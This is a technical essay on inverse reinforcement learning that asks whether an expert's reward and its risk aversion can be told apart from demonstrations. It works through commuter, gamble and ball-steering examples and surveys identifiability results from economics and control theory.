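# Can demonstrations separate what an expert values from how risk-averse the expert is?

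## Reward, risk attitude and what demonstrations can reveal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm called the learner observes an expert, which may be a person or a machine. The learner searches for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal or nearly so. Economists have pursued the same aim since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A program that only copied the drivers would have been simpler, but a learner that has a reward function can optimise it again when circumstances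 change.

Most methods assume that the expert cares only about the average total reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that people in finance, driving and many other settings also care about how the total varies. A cautious expert can therefore behave identically to an expert with unusual tastes.

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and dynamics, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) with which each action leads to each next state. A policy is the expert's rule for choosing actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it:

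G = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

If the process has no fixed end, theorists multiply later rewards by increasing powers of a discount factor γ below 1 so that the sum, called the return G, stays finite. A risk-neutral expert chooses the policy with the highest expected return, E[G].

Suppose a commuter can go to work by train or by car. The train takes 40 minutes every day. The car takes 30 minutes on a clear road and 70 in a jam, and there is a jam one morning in five. If each minute of travel reduces reward by one unit, the expected return is −38 for the car and −40 for the train, so a risk-neutral commuter would drive. If this commuter takes the train, a learner that assumes the commuter is risk-neutral can explain the choice only by changing the reward, adding a penalty for driving equivalent to at least two minutes of travel, perhaps for the price of parking. But the commuter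 may have no objection to driving and take the train because they can't risk arriving half an hour late once a week.

### Four ways to write down a risk attitude

Expected utility is the oldest of the four. The expert maximises

E[U(G)]

where the utility function U increases with the return. A linear U gives risk neutrality. If U is concave, each further unit of return adds less than the one before, so a bad day hurts more than an equally good day helps, and the expert is risk-averse. A convex U makes the expert risk-seeking. Lazzati and Metelli apply U to the return as a whole, which means that the best action can depend on how much reward the expert has already collected, as well as on the current state. They also show that U drops out when the dynamics are deterministic, because the policy with the highest return then has the highest utility too. With the reward known, demonstrations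 in a world without chance carry no information about U.

Entropic risk comes from one particular utility function, U(G) = −exp(−θG), with a single parameter θ > 0 for the degree of risk aversion. In units of return, the value of a policy is

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θG)]

For small θ this is close to E[G] − (θ/2) Var(G), so the expert will accept a lower expected return to reduce variance. The commuter switches from car to train once θ exceeds roughly 0.014 per minute. Reward already received multiplies every option's expected utility by the same factor, so under this utility it does not affect the next choice.

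Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end of the distribution. It is easiest to state for a cost Z, such as minutes of travel:

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over c of c + E[max(Z − c, 0)]/α

This equals the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. For the car at α = 0.5 it is 46 minutes, because the worst half of mornings includes all the mornings with jams and some with clear roads.

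CVaR belongs to the larger class of coherent risk measures, which obey four axioms. A cost that is never higher than another must not count as riskier. A certain extra cost must add exactly its own amount to the risk, and doubling a cost must double its risk. Finally, the risk of two costs together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. (Entropic risk fails the doubling axiom.) Every coherent risk measure on finitely many outcomes has the form

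ρ(Z) = the maximum over q in Q of E_q[Z]

where Q, the risk envelope, is a set of probability distributions. The expert plans as if an opponent could tilt the odds within limits. For CVaR the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, so at α = 0.5 the chance of a jam rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A distortion risk measure tilts the odds through a function g that rises from 0 to 1:

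ρ_g(Z) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(Z > z)) dz, for a cost Z that is never negative

The risk measure is coherent when g is concave. The car's risk under this measure is 30 + 40·g(0.2), so the commuter prefers the train whenever g(0.2) is above one quarter. Even when the reward is known, the daily choice of the train gives only one inequality, on the value of g at 0.2.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes how people do choose and makes no claim about how they should. The expert compares each outcome with a reference point and counts the difference x as a gain or a loss. In a common form, the value of an option is

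Σ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ), with v(x) = x^a for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses

Here λ above 1 represents loss aversion, a between 0 and 1 makes people less sensitive to changes far from the reference point, and w distorts the probabilities, typically by inflating small ones. A later version applies w to cumulative probabilities. Suppose the commuter regards 40 minutes as normal, with a = 1 and no distortion. The car is then worth 8 − 6λ, which is negative for any λ above 4/3, so the commuter takes the train. If 70 minutes is normal, every journey is a gain, so loss aversion has no effect and the same commuter drives. An observer sees only the choice and has to guess the reference point.

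### Identifiability, and why it may be more than the learner needs

A reward or a risk attitude is identifiable if the data determine it, up to differences that never affect behaviour. For example, adding the same constant to every reward does not change behaviour when all episodes have the same length. The feasible set contains every reward, utility or pair of the two that makes the observed behaviour optimal. Further demonstrations in the same environment can at best reveal the expert's policy exactly, so they cannot rule out any member of the set that makes that policy optimal.

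Whether a large feasible set does any harm depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by treating the data source as a function f from rewards to observations, and the application as a function g from rewards to whatever the user wants, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that application if any two rewards that give the same value of f also give the same value of g.

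The commuter example shows both possibilities. Suppose one learner infers that the commuter counts driving as five minutes longer than it takes, while another infers that the commuter minimises the mean travel time over the worst fifth of mornings. Both fit the daily choice of the train, and both still predict the train if jams rise to three mornings in ten. But if jams fall to one morning in ten, the first learner puts the car at 39 minutes, including the extra five, and predicts that the commuter will drive, while the second puts it at 50 and predicts the train. So a learner with the wrong parameters can still predict correctly in some new environments, but finding out which ones requires working out what the rest of the feasible set predicts.

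Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three learning problems:

1. The learner knows the reward and has to infer the utility.
2. The learner knows the utility and has to infer the reward. With a linear utility this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.
3. The learner knows neither and has to infer both.

They call the joint problem the most interesting and the most challenging because it assumes the least, and then infer only the utility as a step towards it. The joint problem is the subject here, but we start with what theorists have established when the risk attitude is taken as given.

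### What is settled for risk-neutral experts

A perfectly optimal expert reveals rather little. It takes its best action every time, so the data contain no trace of how close the second-best action came, and a reward of zero everywhere would make any behaviour optimal. Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, which maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The result is softmax choice:

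π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the temperature τ sets the amount of noise. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same formula by assuming that the expert always takes the best action but responds to things the observer cannot see. Under either interpretation, the observer can infer differences in Q from how often the expert takes each action.

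They do not reveal how Q divides into reward now and value later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any function v of the state whatsoever, the reward

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy π. The count of unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, and the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from the same environment do not remove this freedom. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and adds a second source of ambiguity: rewards for behaviour that the expert never shows.

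The freedom in choosing a reward is harmless until the dynamics change. Suppose a risk-neutral commuter drives to work, and a learner infers a reward that adds 20 minutes to every car trip and subtracts 100 minutes for every jam. With a jam one morning in five, these adjustments cancel on average, and the learner correctly predicts that the commuter will drive. When jams fall to one morning in ten, the car trip takes 34 minutes on average, but the learned reward counts it as 44, so the learner wrongly predicts the train. The learned reward has the old probability of a jam built into it. Rawat and Rust describe this general difficulty for rewards that fit equally well.

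For a risk-averse expert, this ambiguity can disappear. The charge and the credit preserve the mean but make the jam the best outcome. A commuter who minimises the mean of the worst 90 per cent of mornings would drive under the true reward, at 38.9 minutes, and take the train under the altered one, at 43.3. The results for risk-neutral experts therefore do not carry over unchanged, and the feasible set for a risk-averse expert must be analysed separately.

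One remedy is to assume the reward of one action in every state. The policy then determines the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that an incorrect assumption will still fit the data perfectly, but its predictions for new conditions may be wrong.

The other remedy is a second environment. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two settings differ enough in a sense they define. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. With n states and k actions, the two policies give nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the value of each state in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations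 are independent. All 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions passed the test, as did a 100-cell grid in which the two experts differed only in how often their moves went astray.

If some part of the state changes only according to its own past, as the weather does, the test can never succeed, because no number of experts will identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this, but their simulations show that a wrong reward can still be enough to find the best policy in a new environment. They simulated experts crossing a grid under random winds, and after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added nothing. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced. In a simulation of a firm deciding how much to invest, two environments supplied 552 independent equations where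 identification needed 799, but the feasible rewards agreed on the best policy in a third environment with far more volatile productivity. When the learner also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, it could recover the weights exactly.

These results are encouraging, but they concern idealised experts. The proofs assume that the dynamics, discount factors and temperature are known, and Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the two environments are too alike. The assumption about temperature is especially important. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, points out that a larger reward with proportionally more noise can produce the same choices, so an observer who does not know the noise level cannot determine the scale of the reward.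 This scaling leaves a risk-neutral expert's behaviour unchanged, but for a risk-averse expert the scale also affects how much risk lowers the value of a gamble, because a parameter such as θ has meaning only relative to the units of reward.

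## Choices between gambles that fit many pairs of reward and utility

Suppose that every episode consists of one choice, after which the expert receives a single prize x. The return is then r(x), and an expert who maximises expected utility ranks gambles by

E[U(r(x))]

The reward and the utility function appear only in the composite function u(x) = U(r(x)). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of some function u. Those preferences determine u up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, neither of which changes any choice. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that u is determined this precisely only if we require the preferences to be represented by an expected value, a qualification that many post-war economists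 missed. The exponential of the expected utility, for example, would rank all gambles in the same order.

With enough gambles a learner can therefore recover u, but no number of gambles will show how u divides into r and U. Take any increasing function h, replace the reward r by h(r), and replace U by the composition of U with the inverse of h. The two changes cancel:

U(h⁻¹(h(r(x)))) = U(r(x))

Every reward that ranks the prizes in the right order is feasible, because some utility function will make up the difference.

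### Four prizes

Let the prizes be 0, 2, 6 and 11, and consider two pairs of reward and utility function that could describe the expert. In pair A, the reward equals the prize and the utility function is U(G) = √G, so the expert is risk-averse. In pair B, the expert is risk-neutral and the reward is the square root of the prize, so each further unit of prize is worth less to the expert.

The expert chooses between a sure 6 and a gamble that pays 11 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Under either pair, the expert takes the gamble when p√11 exceeds √6, that is, when p is above about 0.74. If the sure prize is 2, the threshold is about 0.43 under both. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(11) = 1, these thresholds equal u(6) and u(2), which determine every other choice between gambles on the four prizes, so the learner can learn nothing more from such gambles.

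If noise in the expert's choices acts on expected utility, the choice frequencies depend only on u and the temperature, so they do not help separate reward from risk aversion. A learner could instead assume that the noise acts on the return that the expert would accept for sure in place of each gamble. How often the expert picks a sure 11 over a sure 6 would then be evidence about r(11) − r(6). This difference is larger than r(6) − r(2) in pair A and smaller in pair B, so the choice frequencies could separate the pairs, but only because of the assumption about noise.

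### What changes when rewards add up

Now suppose an episode has two steps, with a prize at each. The expert can choose 6 and then 6, or 11 and then 2, both with certainty. Under pair A the returns are 12 and 13, so the expert chooses 11 and then 2. Under pair B they are 2√6, about 4.90, and √11 + √2, about 4.73, so the expert chooses 6 and then 6. This one choice between certain outcomes is therefore enough to distinguish the two pairs, which is impossible with gambles on single prizes.

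This works because comparing sums of rewards amounts to comparing differences between rewards. The expert chooses 11+2 over 6+6 exactly when r(11) − r(6) is greater than r(6) − r(2). Applying an increasing function h to the rewards keeps them in the same order, but it can change which of the two differences is larger. The utility function doesn't affect the choice, because the outcomes are certain.

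Once choices between certainties have determined the reward, gambles on totals can reveal U. Suppose the expert can choose between getting 11 on exactly one of the two steps and a fair coin flip between 11 on both and 0 on both. These options are equally good under pair B, but under pair A the first has utility √11, about 3.32, and the second has expected utility half of √22, about 2.35. Earlier winnings can also distinguish the pairs. If the expert has already collected a prize of 100 in the same episode, the probability threshold for gambling on 11 instead of taking 6 falls from 0.74 to 0.55 under pair A but stays at 0.74 under pair B.

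To see how far this goes in general, suppose that two pairs, one with reward r and the other with reward h(r), explain the expert's choices equally well in all two-step episodes. Suppose also that the rewards r available at each step fill an interval, so that totals fill one as well, and that the expert may face any combination of steps. For any rewards a and b in the interval, the midpoint (a + b)/2 is available too. Under r, the expert is indifferent between receiving a and then b and receiving the midpoint twice. The same must hold under h(r), so

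h(a) + h(b) = 2h((a + b)/2)

Fix the values of h at the two ends of the interval. The equation gives its value at the midpoint, then at the quarter points, the eighths and so on, and all of these lie on the straight line between the ends. Because h is increasing, it cannot stray from the line anywhere in between. Therefore

h(t) = ct + d, with c > 0

The constant d adds the same amount to every episode of equal length, and it must be zero if the expert also chooses between episodes of different lengths. The factor c changes the units of reward. With an exponential utility, it also changes θ to θ/c, which matters in the next case, where people steer a ball. Apart from this choice of units, the expert's behaviour determines both the reward and the utility function.

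### Why one environment usually falls short

The derivation needs exact midpoints, and an environment with only a few rewards may have none. With the four prizes and pair A, the ten possible combinations of prizes over two steps give ten different totals between 0 and 22. Suppose a learner has seen the expert's choices between all these totals, including every gamble on them. If the reward is instead r(x) = xᵏ, the ten combinations keep the same order as under pair A for any k between about 0.72 and 1.14. (Below that range 6+6 ranks above 11+2, and above it 11+0 ranks above 6+6.) For any such k, the learner can draw a new utility function that gives each combination the same utility as before, and this function is increasing because the order is unchanged. The new pair reproduces every choice the expert makes, sure or risky. The value of each further unit of prize may therefore be falling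 or rising, and the learner could not determine which even with unlimited data from this environment.

If the learner assumes that U is a power function, only k = 1 remains possible, but the expert's behaviour does not establish this assumption either. Longer episodes can narrow the possibilities without such an assumption. Over three steps, indifference between 2+2+2 and 6+0+0 would show that r(6) is exactly three times r(2), if r(0) = 0. But an expert in a single environment seldom faces such a choice, because the dynamics limit which rewards can follow one another and with what probabilities. The learner also sees only the policy that the expert prefers. Several environments supply more comparisons, and Lazzati and Metelli find that they help even when the learner already knows the reward.

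### Value under certainty and utility under risk

Decision theorists knew of this ambiguity well before anyone wrote programs to infer rewards. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble pays four oranges on average, so the usual definition makes this person risk-averse. But suppose going from no oranges to three is worth as much to them as going from three to eight. Then the gamble and the three oranges have the same average value, so the indifference shows no aversion to risk itself.

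Dyer and Sarin use a function v(x) for how strongly a person prefers one certain outcome to another, and they write utility under risk as a further function of v. Their v corresponds to the reward, and the further function corresponds to U. Economists usually measure risk aversion by −u″/u′, the curvature of the composite relative to its slope. Dyer and Sarin show that it splits in two:

−u″(x)/u′(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x) + v′(x) · [−U″(v(x))/U′(v(x))]

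The term −v″/v′ measures how quickly extra units lose value, and the rest measures aversion to risk in units of value. For pairs A and B the total is 1/(2x), which comes entirely from aversion to risk in pair A and entirely from the falling value of extra units in pair B. The terms can also cancel, as in one of Dyer and Sarin's cases, where v(x) = √x and U(v) = v². This person chooses gambles by their average payout, so an observer would call them risk-neutral, although they seek risk relative to value.

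Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, ask the same question about money. A person is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $5,000, which is worth $2,500 on average. Bell and Raiffa ask how much of the $1,000 gap comes from the feeling that the first $2,500 is worth far more than the second, which they call strength of preference, and how much comes from nervousness about the gamble, which they call intrinsic risk aversion. Dyer and Sarin's method would find the sum that the person considers halfway in value between $0 and $5,000. If that sum is $2,000, then $500 of the gap is due to value and $500 to risk. If it is $1,250, as it would be for someone whose value is the square root of the money, the person is risk-seeking relative to value, even though the gamble is worth less to them than its average.

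There is some evidence that people differ in both respects. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* describes a field study of how 253 farmers approached price risk in two consecutive years, and concludes that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct. That conclusion depends on a sound measure of v, which Dyer and Sarin say is hard to get. A researcher can infer v from choices between lotteries, but only by assuming that no separate attitude to risk affects those choices. Asking what people would pay to exchange one outcome for another works only if money and the outcome contribute additively to value. Direct ratings need neither assumption, but researchers can't check them against choices.

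The economist John Harsanyi held that preferences between lotteries *should* depend only on how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, with nothing added by attitudes to risk. If he is right, an expert who reasons properly always has a linear U, and pair B is the correct description. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn refused to equate utility with strength of preference because the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk. In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Rakesh Sarin worked out the assumptions that Harsanyi's view requires. The key one is that the difference a person feels between two options in one state of the world does not depend on what both options yield in other states. Dyer and Sarin note that the standard axioms of expected utility do not imply this condition, so a learner who relies on it adds an assumption to the theory.

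### Whether there is anything to separate

Many economists have denied that strength of preference under certainty has any behavioural meaning. Baccelli and Mongin break this position, which they call ordinalism, into three claims: utility functions merely represent preferences, preferences merely rank options, and choices reveal only the ranking. Roy Allen wrote in 1935 that a person's ability to order increments of preference cannot be expressed in acts of choice, and that only introspection or questioning could support it. *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (Wakker 1994) quotes Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 called a numerical utility under certainty "a meaningless concept anyway". On this view, pairs A and B are two descriptions of the same expert, and asking which is correct makes no sense.

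This is fair for choices between gambles on single prizes, because nothing the expert does could favour one pair of reward and utility over another. But the choice between 6+6 and 11+2 is also something the expert does, and it shows which of two differences in reward is larger. One can accept that utility only represents preferences and still reject the claim that choices reveal nothing beyond a ranking. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend this position, which they find in the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In later work, Baccelli lists the usual ways of giving utility differences a meaning: choice under risk, choice over time, or some other structure in which separate parts add up. Relying on choice under risk would be circular here, because we are trying to separate reward from risk aversion in those same choices, so the meaning has to come from additivity.

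The most developed version of this reply that we found is Alaoui and Penta's *What's in a u?* (2025). They imagine two onlookers who see the same cautious choices between gambles on money. One attributes the caution to each extra unit of money being worth less than the last, and the other to a dislike of risk. To separate these explanations, Alaoui and Penta introduce a second good, y, whose value adds to that of money m, so that under certainty the person maximises f(m) + y. The amount of y that the person would accept in exchange for each sum of money reveals f without any gambles. Choices between gambles then reveal a function g, and the utility of money is g(f(m)). In a two-step episode, the reward at one step serves as y for the reward at the other.

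Alaoui and Penta also assume that the amount of y a person has never changes their preferences between gambles on money. g must then be either linear or exponential, and the exponential form is the one behind entropic risk. Pair A violates this assumption because its expert becomes bolder after collecting 100, but the trade-offs under certainty would still identify the reward. Alaoui and Penta show that even when no good is known to add in exactly this way, a suitable substitute determines f and g up to a single factor, which multiplies f and divides the risk parameter. This is the same freedom to choose units that the factor c left above.

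The reply is persuasive only to the extent that value is additive. In a Markov decision process it is additive by definition, so the objection fails within the model. But a person who takes 6+6 over 11+2 may just like even payments, and a learner that assumes additivity would mistake this preference for diminishing marginal value. Alaoui and Penta derive conditions that observable choices must satisfy if the second good is suitable. Checking these conditions can catch some failures of additivity, though meeting them does not prove that the good is suitable.

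Wakker prefers a single utility function that applies with or without risk, just as physicists use one notion of mass however they measure it. He models the rest of the risk attitude as a distortion of probabilities. He says that separating v from utility under risk had lost favour by then, partly because other researchers had traced apparent differences between the two to measurement error, unstable preferences and distorted probabilities. The most fundamental reason, he says, was doubt about whether anyone could observe v.

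In a third description of our expert, based on his approach, the reward equals the prize, U is linear, and the expert treats a probability p of the better prize as p². The expert then takes the gamble on 11 or 0 over a sure 6 when 11p² exceeds 6, which gives the same threshold of 0.74, and the thresholds agree for every gamble between one prize and nothing. But the descriptions imply different choices when both prizes are above zero. If a gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of 11 and otherwise 2, an expert described by pair A or B takes it over a sure 6, while the expert who distorts probabilities values it at 5.24 and takes the 6. So gambles on single prizes can separate distorted probabilities from the composite u, but they still cannot show how u divides into reward and utility.

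### Any behaviour fits any reward

Everything so far assumes that the expert maximises the expectation of some increasing function of the return, perhaps with distorted probabilities. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which can be any rule for turning rewards into policies. Risk aversion, short-sightedness and forgetfulness are features of the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the learner knows π and the environment perfectly.

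Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on the reward. Whatever policy a machine then follows on the person's behalf, there is a reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

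Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours absurd answers, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. One such answer combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that looks only one step ahead with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third combines the negative of that reward with a planner that minimises it. Any compatible pair already contains enough information to compute π, and a few more lines of code turn π into one of these answers, so in any reasonable programming language they are close to the shortest explanation available. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost no code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

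The claim that a sensible account of a human is longer than these is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account would need a lot of detail, for instance to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person. The negative result does not depend on the conjecture, because a reward and its opposite are about equally simple either way.

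Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand that Bob can beat only with an unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives. We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would already have to assume a good deal about how people pursue their aims to interpret what we saw. Observing her in more environments does not help in general, because someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R will act alike in all of them.

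To get past this result, a learner needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The additivity argument relies on several. It assumes that U is increasing, which rules out the planner that minimises its reward, and that the expert maximises expected utility, which rules out the planner that ignores rewards. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does is harder to exclude, because it makes the observed behaviour optimal even for an ordinary risk-neutral expert. To exclude it, we must also require rewards to belong to outcomes such as prizes and to stay the same when the environment changes.

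Other researchers assume more and get more definite answers. For their two-environment result, Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly how the expert plans. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) starts from a finite list of possible risk attitudes and assumes that the true one is on it. Behaviour can sometimes refute such assumptions. An expert who consistently gambles on 11 or 0 when the chance of 11 is 70 per cent, but takes the sure 6 when that chance is 80 per cent, fits no pair of reward and increasing utility. But even when a pair fits, different assumptions about the planner may fit the same behaviour with a different reward.

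## Steering a ball against random noise

Suppose the learner can assume entropic risk, so a single number θ describes the expert's risk attitude. In one simple control problem, a single number also describes what the expert values, and we can work out exactly which observations determine both numbers.

A ball lies at a distance x from a target. The expert moves it by u, a random disturbance w moves it again, and it stops at

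x′ = x + u + w

The disturbance has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s. The expert pays u² for effort and q·x′² for missing the target, so q measures how much a miss matters relative to effort. The expert chooses u to minimise

(2/θ) log E[exp(θ(u² + q·x′²)/2)]

Apart from a factor of two, this is entropic risk with the return equal to minus half the cost.

### A risk-averse expert who looks risk-neutral

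Let m = x + u be the place where the ball would stop if nothing disturbed it. The effort is certain, so the expectation concerns only the miss. For a normal disturbance,

E[exp(θq(m + w)²/2)] = (1 − θqs)^(−1/2) · exp(θqm² / (2(1 − θqs)))

as long as θqs is below 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by 2/θ turns the expert's objective into

u² + q̂(x + u)² + a constant, where 1/q̂ = 1/q − θs

The constant depends on the noise but not on u. A risk-neutral expert with state cost q̂ minimises the same expression apart from the constant, so the two experts act identically wherever the ball is. Both choose

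u = −kx, with k = q̂/(1 + q̂)

Control theorists call k the gain. Here it is the fraction of the deviation that the expert corrects.

If q = 1, θ = 0.5 and s = 1, then q̂ is 2 and the gain is 0.67. A learner that assumes risk neutrality will infer q = 2 and reproduce every move exactly, and further demonstrations at this noise level will never expose the mistake. Every pair with 1/q = 0.5 + θ fits the demonstrations. One such pair is q = 4 and θ = −0.25, which describes an expert who likes risk, so the data don't determine the sign of θ.

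There is another way to see why caution looks like a larger q. Imagine an opponent who chooses w after the expert has moved, and who pays w²/(θs) for doing so. The worst this opponent can do is

the maximum over w of q(m + w)² − w²/(θs) = q̂m²

In our example, the opponent always doubles the remaining distance. If the ball starts at 3, the expert moves it back by 2 to 1, and the opponent then pushes it to 2. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the general form of this equivalence between an exponential cost and a game against the disturbance.

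### Two noise levels

The two explanations come apart when the noise changes. The risk-neutral expert with q = 2 ignores s altogether, because additive noise raises the average cost of every move by the same amount. The risk-averse expert corrects more when there is more noise:

| Noise variance s | Gain k of the risk-averse expert | 1/k | Gain of the risk-neutral reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
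| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.95 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

The reciprocal of the gain is a straight line in s:

1/k = 1 + 1/q − θs

A learner that has seen two noise levels can draw this line and find both θ and q. As s rises by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1, 1/k falls by 0.45, so θ is 0.5. Extending the line back to s = 0 gives 1/k = 2, so q is 1. A third noise level tests the model, because its point must lie on the same line if the model is correct.

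The noise levels should be far apart so that a small error in the gain has less effect on the estimate of θ. If the learner overestimates the gain at the lower noise level by 0.01, its estimate of θ falls from 0.5 to 0.46 when that level is s = 0.1, but to 0.26 when it is s = 0.9.

The kind of noise also matters. Suppose larger movements cause larger disturbances, with variance s + vu². Even a risk-neutral expert then has an extra reason to move gently, and the gain becomes q/(1 + q + qv). With q = 2, it falls from 0.67 to 0.5 as v rises from 0 to 0.5. So a gain that depends on noise is evidence about the expert's attitude to risk only if the disturbance doesn't depend on the expert's movements.

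Noise in the expert's own input can also be uninformative. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, adds random noise to a controller's chosen input and penalises the controller for the input that results. The best gain does not change, even though the noise also disturbs the state. The gain stays the same in our problem because the objective, for any realised u, is a constant plus (1 + q̂)(u + kx)². The expert wants u to be as close as possible to −kx, and with symmetric noise the best aim is still −kx. Varying the noise would therefore give a learner no information about θ. Jang finds that the gain does change if the controller is penalised only for the input it intended.

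### The unit of cost

We have taken the price of effort to be 1. If it is r, so that the expert pays r·u² + q·x′², the line becomes

1/k = 1 + r/q − rθs

Its intercept and slope now determine only r/q and rθ, which are two numbers for three unknowns. More noise levels cannot help, because the choice of units is still free, as it was with gambles on totals. Multiplying r and q by any positive number c and dividing θ by c changes none of the expert's choices. For example, an expert with r = 1, q = 1 and θ = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with r = 4, q = 4 and θ = 0.125.

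*A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) points out that multiplying both costs by the same positive number does not change a risk-neutral expert's gain. But if we multiply both costs by 1.5 and keep θ at 0.5, our risk-averse expert's gain at s = 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.8.

The learner therefore has to fix some cost as the unit, and effort is a natural choice, with r = 1. This choice doesn't affect predictions of one expert's behaviour, but it limits comparisons between experts. Suppose the line for a second expert is twice as steep. With effort as the unit, the second expert has twice the θ. But the second expert may instead have the same θ and feel every cost twice as strongly, and no behaviour in this task could distinguish these possibilities.

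### Where the model breaks down

As θqs approaches 1, q̂ grows without limit and the gain approaches 1, so the expert tries to cancel the whole deviation however much effort it takes. For q = 1 and θ = 0.5, this happens as s approaches 2. The probability density of a disturbance w falls like exp(−w²/(2s)), while the exponential of its cost grows like exp(θqw²/2). Once θq exceeds 1/s, the exponential grows faster than the density falls, and the expectation is infinite for every action u. All actions are then equally bad under the model, so it no longer predicts which one the expert will choose.

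No real person is in this position, because a real ball cannot roll infinitely far. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* notes that the objective is well defined for every θ when the dynamics are bounded, so the breakdown comes from combining a normal distribution with a quadratic cost. The breakdown is also a reason not to trust the straight line near its end, where a small change in noise changes q̂ enormously.

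### Many moves

The argument extends to longer episodes if we work backwards from the end. Suppose the expert moves the ball twice and incurs a cost for its position after each move, with the values above. The last move is the problem we have just solved, with a gain of 0.67. If the expert makes that move optimally, a ball at x₁ beforehand leads to a further cost of 0.67·x₁², plus a constant. The position after the first move therefore has a total weight of 1.67. Risk aversion also increases this weight, to 1/(1/1.67 − 0.5) = 10, so the gain on the first move is 0.91. Costs already incurred do not affect the expert's choice, just as earlier rewards do not under entropic risk.

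Jacobson solved the general problem in 1973, for any number of steps and any linear dynamics. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) explains that the controller computes its moves from the future cost as a risk-neutral one does, but the weights in that cost depend on the noise and the risk parameter. Whittle later extended the theory to controllers that receive only noisy measurements of the state, and *iRiSC* (2021) builds on both results to control nonlinear systems.

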